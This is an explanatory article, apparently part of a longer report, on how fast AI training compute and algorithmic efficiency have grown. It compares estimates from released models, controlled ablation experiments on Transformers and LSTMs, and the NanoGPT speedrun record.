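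OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final training run is only one use of a company's chips, so its size can fall while total compute grows. OpenAI's power capacity is therefore a better sign of steady investment than the size of each model's final training run.

Construction times also delay the effect of investment decisions on computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so much of the capacity that opens in 2026 reflects decisions from 2024. A few months of pessimism among investors need not interrupt projects already under way. If the pessimism lasts, new capacity will still fall, but later, and companies that cut their plans at the same time will run short of new sites at about the same time.

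Chip orders can change faster than building plans. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had its chips running within weeks of getting access to finished buildings in late 2025. A quarter's worth of idle chips would have tied up billions of dollars, so it had good reason to hurry. Its capacity grew unevenly, by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the four quarters of 2025.

A total built up over many years smooths out such steps, as cumulative production does in Wright's law, but the stock of AI compute is growing too fast to be smoothed much this way. The world's stock tripled in 2025, by You's estimate. If so, about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year, and a bad year for new purchases would have clearly shown in the total.

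### How long the leading firms can outgrow the rest

The supply of compute outside the leading labs is finite. You illustrates this by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, to 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. Soon afterwards they would hold all of the world's AI compute and could grow only as fast as the total. If more than two frontier developers grew this fast, they would reach this limit sooner.

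You therefore expects frontier compute growth to slow, a few labs to dominate the industry, or both. The largest users' share of compute affects how smoothly the total grows as well as how fast. If two labs each used 40% of the world's compute and many small users shared the rest, the effective number of users would be about three, and one lab's change of plan could move the total.

The whole industry could in principle speed up instead, but total AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading labs had used up the reserve, spending would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing 4× a year, even with better chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's gross world product. In You's view, this would be feasible only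 if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

However, revenue has grown extraordinarily fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. You considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable, but it shows why investors have kept paying for more compute.

A slowdown could be gradual. If spending on chips stopped rising, the computing power sold each year would still grow by about 49% at the recent pace of chip improvement. Developers could also keep their largest training runs growing quickly for a while after growth in total compute slowed, by shifting compute to final runs from experiments or from serving products. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its products, and in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments.

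## AI algorithmic efficiency estimated from released models

AI developers make progress both by using more training compute and by getting more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute they need to reach a given level of performance. The leading labs keep most of their methods secret, so outsiders estimate the rate of improvement from released models. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, a test score and a release date.

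### Two ways to estimate the rate

The direct method is to pick a fixed score and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. Plotting these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a line gives the rate of efficiency improvement. If one model reaches the score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another does so a year later with 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold.

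Such lines often rest on a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an extreme case in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or about 244-million-fold in a year.

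The other method is to fit all the models at once with an equation that links performance to compute and time. This uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on the equation chosen.

### A smooth curve from a smooth equation

The best-known estimate of this second kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text, a quantity called the loss. In simplified form, their equation is

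loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−ht)

Here N is the number of adjustable parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The constants g and h measure how fast methods improve. A year of progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying N by e^(g/α) and D by e^(h/β) would. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g/α + h/β) a year.

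The fit gave a factor of 2.7 a year, so the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% range of 2 to 22 months for this halving time. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 yields a gain of about 22,000×. They call this extrapolation naive and found no gain as large as 10,000× in their data.

This curve is smooth partly by assumption. The terms e^(−gt) and e^(−ht) each fall by a constant percentage every year, however unevenly the inventions behind them reduced compute needs. Suppose one invention in the middle of a decade cut compute needs a thousandfold and nothing else changed. If models were spread evenly over the decade, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of those needs would show them halving every eight months.

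Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed by letting it differ before and after a cutoff year. They found a pronounced difference only when the cutoff was the start of 2017, but they had too little data to detect smaller changes. Equations in which the exponents α and β changed over time predicted the loss of held-out models nearly as well as the main equation did, so its good fit is weak evidence that progress was steady.

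The transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use, cut compute needs by an estimated factor of about 7 (95% range 3 to 46). This one invention accounts for about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress.

### Labs choose how much compute to use

The equation also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that labs differ, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. This can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

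If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to scale. This overstates the value of extra compute, so a given improvement in methods seems equivalent to a smaller increase in compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If labs with better methods train smaller models instead, the estimated rate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between scale and the quality of methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

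Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill estimates that progress may be overstated about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of eight months. The ninefold figure is a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data. For selection to cause a ninefold overstatement, better methods would also have to go with smaller scale. Leading labs are usually thought to have both better methods and more compute, which would imply an understatement.

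A partial remedy is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, though a developer may still choose more compute for its better designs. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, comparing three periods instead of assuming exponential progress. Methods shared across the field cut compute needs 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year between their midpoints. Three periods are too few to show whether this progress was smooth.

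Even after accounting for compute, date and developer, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th. That gap equals about three years of shared progress.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Tests stop being useful for tracking progress once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) therefore combines many tests into a single scale of capability. It estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, then attributes any remaining improvement over time to better methods. The central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows 6× a year, but estimates range from 1× to 50× depending on which Llama generation is used.

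They also looked for a change in how fast the most capable models were improving, and found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024. However, the same search detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The measured pace also covers all gains in capability, including those from growing compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses the direct method again. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a score that some model has already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the result is possible and can train on the leader's output.

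For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher drew a separate line for each of a dozen score levels. The median slope was 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 57×, rounded up in the title. The slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000×. The steepest line began with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less estimated compute, though methods had not improved that much in a week. Without this level, the weighted average would be about 25×.

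One commenter on the post thought even the lower figures were somewhat too high, because developers increasingly tailor training to the tests and because the estimate leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to work through a problem at length before answering. The commenter still agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all training, including the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or reasoning model.

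| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.5–64× | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5× | – | Progress shared by all developers on one test |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× | Many tests, without distilled models |
| Scher | 16× or 57× | 2–30,000× across score levels | Catch-up, including distilled models |
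| Epoch AI essay | 10× | 2–50× | Best guess for all training |

The newer studies include some gains from later training stages, which the 2024 paper excluded, and they measure answers to test questions instead of text prediction. Their higher figures therefore need not mean that invention has sped up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2–6× a year.

### Better data or better algorithms?

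If methods became 10× more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are. One explanation is that "algorithmic" progress consists largely of better training data.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers added vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge acknowledges that the argument is based on experience and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

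In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested seven training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025 on small models. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute for Grok 4, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by 3.7. If these savings were independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the newest data and recipe together saved only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han nevertheless found little interaction between data and recipe in the test scores themselves.

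The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little room for useless text, so careful filtering helps it more than a large one. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Many improvements to training recipes were meant to keep very large runs stable, so they save no compute in a small one. The test questions were mostly easy multiple-choice ones, and models trained on a dataset with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse on them than models trained on the 2019 web pages.

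*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates a smaller gain from data quality, about 2–4× since GPT-2 for a dataset of fixed size. Gundlach attributes much of the apparent improvement in data to more efficient use of it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, and later replications trained on each text only once needed far fewer words in total. Gundlach finds the data quality explanation more plausible for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

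### Distillation and uncounted compute

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion parameters slightly outscored one with 235 billion on a mathematics competition, despite using nearly 60,000 times less training compute. That figure can't include the compute used to train the much larger teacher model. Including it would erase most of the gain, at least for the first small model trained on the teacher's output.

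Whether to include distilled models depends on the question. Scher includes them because anyone catching up can use existing models. Distilled models are weaker evidence about progress at the frontier, since a lab can't distil a capability that no model has yet.

Distillation can also transfer frontier advances to cheaper models year after year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this single invention can bring repeated gains because the teacher models keep improving. A small student of this year's best model may match a larger student of last year's, even if nobody has improved the distillation technique.

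### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes divides progress into five categories: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, tuning to particular hardware, data, and changes that efficiency does not capture well, such as training models to reason. Byrnes estimates that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer and the choice of good settings for it. Tuning to hardware can improve efficiency only until chips run at full capacity.

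As a rough check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The 600-fold saving could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from core algorithms, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to the total. If they are about right, no category dominated, and the effective number of causes is 3.7.

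A commenter on the first version of the essay objected that Byrnes had relied on experiments with a few older techniques, and listed 15 newer ones from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer. One of them, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, may double efficiency by itself. In the revised version, Byrnes mentioned some of these techniques and raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10×. Another objection was that reasoning training counts as efficiency, since it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Reasoning training also needs both a new algorithm and new practice problems, so the credit cannot be divided cleanly between the two.

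The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, a Google DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common test with about a tenth of the compute. They took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about twenty times as many books. Both explanations fit the released results, and distinguishing them would require an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

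### How many inventions, and how large?

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency could come from one invention, from three or four that each halve compute needs, or from 45 that each save 5%. For a single product, the size of the yearly departures from the trend gives a rough count of the inventions. This method hardly works for AI models because their efficiency varies so much, even among models from the same developer and period.

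The trend can also continue without new inventions. Suppose, as Byrnes does, that the transformer's advantage over older designs grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 because models got larger. A researcher comparing 2025 models with the older designs would find an extra 39% of progress a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since 2018. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this can make one invention look like a steady flow of them. Comparing models from different years that used the same training compute would in principle reveal the mistake, but later models in the data usually used more compute, so the effect of scale is hard to separate from the effect of new algorithms.

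People inside the labs know more about the individual steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and occasionally of about 10×. It takes about thirteen 1.2× improvements to equal one of 10×. Amodei did not say how many of each size there were, but guessed a total rate of about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this total counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use may fall from 60% to 40%. When engineers restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5× gain from better software, even though the whole increase since the purchase is already counted as growth in compute.

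## Controlled experiments on AI algorithms

An experimenter can separate the effects of methods, data and size by training small models that differ in only one respect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They have since revised their figures, and those below come from the current version unless stated otherwise.

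### Removing one improvement at a time

Researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component with an older version. They then retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The extra compute gives the newer component's compute-equivalent gain. Researchers call this kind of test an ablation.

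| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | The schedule of the first Transformers | Under 1.05× |

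No single change doubled efficiency, and the separate gains did not multiply when changes were combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reverting four components together: the position encoding, the rescaling, the function inside each layer and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network common before the Transformer, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The predicted gain over the LSTM was 21.7×, and the measured gain was 7.9×.

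Their explanation is that the parts of a modern design suit one another. An old engine may run worse in a modern car than in the car it was built for, so swapping in one old part at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33× comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7×.

Small improvements therefore explain little of the 22,000×. The total at this small scale is only about 76×, even including estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word.

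### Comparing methods at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The rest, the reducible loss, followed a power law in training compute C:

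reducible loss = A × C^(−a)

| Design | Exponent a | Fall in reducible loss when compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two Transformers improve almost in parallel, so the newer components save about the same percentage of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

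### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose an old method's reducible loss is A × C^(−a) and a new method's is B × C^(−b), with b larger than a. Let the old method use compute C, and let C′ be the compute with which the new method reaches the same loss. Then

A × C^(−a) = B × C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

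If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, which makes the power 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

Developers train with the new method, so it is often more natural to ask how much compute the old method would have needed to match its performance. In terms of C′, the same gain grows as C′^(b/a − 1), with an exponent of 0.39.

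The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. With the rounded exponents, the gain over LSTMs would grow by 48% a year if the LSTM's compute grows at that rate, and by 73% if the Transformer's does. Gundlach and colleagues give about 63%. The table uses their figure for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, starting from an assumed gain of 100×.

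| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 2× |
| 2 | 17 | 266× | 2× |
| 4 | 283 | 706× | 2× |
| 6 | 4,750 | 1,876× | 2× |

Nobody invents anything during these six years, yet algorithmic efficiency measured against an LSTM rises along a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it stays constant, because the mixture-of-experts design is assumed to halve compute needs at every scale. Both columns are correct, since an LSTM developer would fall further behind every year, while a lab that already uses Transformers would improve only by using more compute.

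Progress measured this way is as smooth as the growth in compute, no matter how irregularly inventions arrive. If compute only doubled each year, the gain over LSTMs would grow by about 27% a year instead of 63%, and if compute stopped growing, the gain would stop growing too.

### Rebuilding the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. They also included a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training text. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow by about 3.2 times.

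| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The gain from the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. It is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the formula in the paper. These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

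Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The effective number of causes is about 1.8, compared with about six for solar panels, so averaging over many inventions cannot have made this progress steady.

Compute growth does not smooth out everything either. At 2017 compute levels, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. On a log scale, that is more than half of the total gain, or about six years of progress at the reconstructed average of 2.1× a year. The reconstruction therefore has a large jump when developers switch to the Transformer, followed by years of growth as they scale up.

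### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The share of the gain that comes from scale-dependent changes is more certain than the total gain. An abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML gives a total of 6,930× for the same period, about twice the current figure, and attributes close to 90% of it to scale-dependent changes. An earlier summary from MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, put that share at 91% for the larger models of 2025. For those models, Forethought cites a total of 21,400×, or 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

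The main objection is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Reaching the models of 2023 means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and the gap between the exponents might change over that range. If the gap is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, even when the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The statistical error of the fits is much smaller, but it does not cover errors in tuning or in the assumed minimum loss. Experiments on small models have misled researchers before, and were part of the reason Kaplan's rule was wrong.

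The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did try to make the comparison fair. They tuned the LSTM's learning rate separately, tested a two-layer version, which did worse, and removed a technique called dropout, which improved the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design changes the exponent. One found steeper improvement for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech, while others found little difference between designs.

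Untested inventions are less of a threat to the main conclusion. The reconstructed total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× gain estimated from released models. Even if small untested improvements accounted for the whole difference, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Growth in compute may also affect when inventions arrive. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought adds that a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. This may explain why the flaw in Kaplan's rule went unnoticed until 2022, since it did little harm before training runs became very large.

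### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an online competition, provides an unusually complete record of small improvements. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. The rules on the project page, Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), forbid changes to the training and test data and require enough repeated runs to show that the result was not luck. Almost everything else is allowed, although *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's analysis of the competition, notes a limit of about 124 million active parameters.

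The baseline took 45 minutes in May 2024. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, 36 contributors had cut this to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, a 31-fold speedup over 77 records including the baseline.

| Date | Record time (minutes) | Speedup since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | – |
| End of September 2024 | 31.4 | 1.4× |
| End of December 2024 | 3.57 | 8.8× |
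| End of January 2025 | 2.93 | 1.2× |
| July 2025 | About 3 | None |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | 1.3× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 1.6× |

The records came at very uneven intervals. Nobody set one between early June and early October 2024, and then 15 came in less than three months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when it started falling again. A change in the timing rules added a few seconds in early 2025, but this does not explain the long pause.

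The steps were much less uneven in size. The largest step cut the time by 32% and combined several changes. Jordan's list of the first 20 improvements, which together gave a 15-fold speedup, has an effective number of about 12. The next 56 improvements together only halved the time, each cutting it by a little over 1% on average. For the whole history, the effective number is roughly 18, ten times that of the reconstruction from LSTMs.

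Since January 2025, the average percentage gain per record has stayed about the same. In a later analysis, METR estimates that each further 1% gain takes around 16 hours of human work. The estimate is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the rest, and the records omit failed attempts. If it is roughly right, progress over this period depended mainly on how much time people put in, which fits the steady-inputs explanation. Human work may not remain the main input, since four of the 77 records already credit an AI agent alongside a person.

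A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5× a year, but much of it was catching up. The baseline resembled GPT-2, from 2019, and early contestants mostly applied methods that others had published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to directly imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to newly invented ones. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6× a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations, while running them faster contributed only about 1.1×.

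The speedrun also suggests that the ablations missed some gains. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments at this scale predict a 2.85× gain, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at one size or on this one test, but also thinks the paper probably left out some inventions.

Unlike the Transformer, the speedrun improvements seem to save slightly less at larger scales. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2's largest model on a common test at 40% of the baseline's cost, a 2.5-fold saving. The small version was by then about 3.5 times as fast as its own baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, but they don't suggest that the gain grows with compute.

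### Data, later training and the years since 2023

The closest to a replication in 2026 is Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They did not include LSTMs, so they could not check the widening gap. Their combined rate of 1.57× a year for recipes and data nearly matches the speedrun's 1.6×, but probably by coincidence, because the speedrun holds data fixed. Both rates are well below most estimates from released models. That would make sense if many gains appear only at large scale, though small experiments may also miss gains for other reasons.

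Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own tests of training data, but Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text became harmful with enough compute. The benefit of mixture-of-experts designs may instead grow with scale. Forethought cites two studies of these designs, one putting their advantage at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that it kept growing. If the advantage does grow, the constant 2× in the table of imaginary models is too low, and progress would not be zero even when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

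The experiments also leave out methods for handling long texts, which Byrnes calls very important in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. They cover nothing after 2023. The largest omission is reasoning training, which by one estimate is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer then takes more computation. That gain is as much as three years of progress at the reconstructed average rate. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably works better on larger models, but no experiment has measured how the gain changes with scale.

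Scale-dependence also cannot explain all recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models became more capable over the year before its 2026 essay, though training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely cause. An old invention can produce further measured gains only while compute grows, so improvements in such a year must come from something new.
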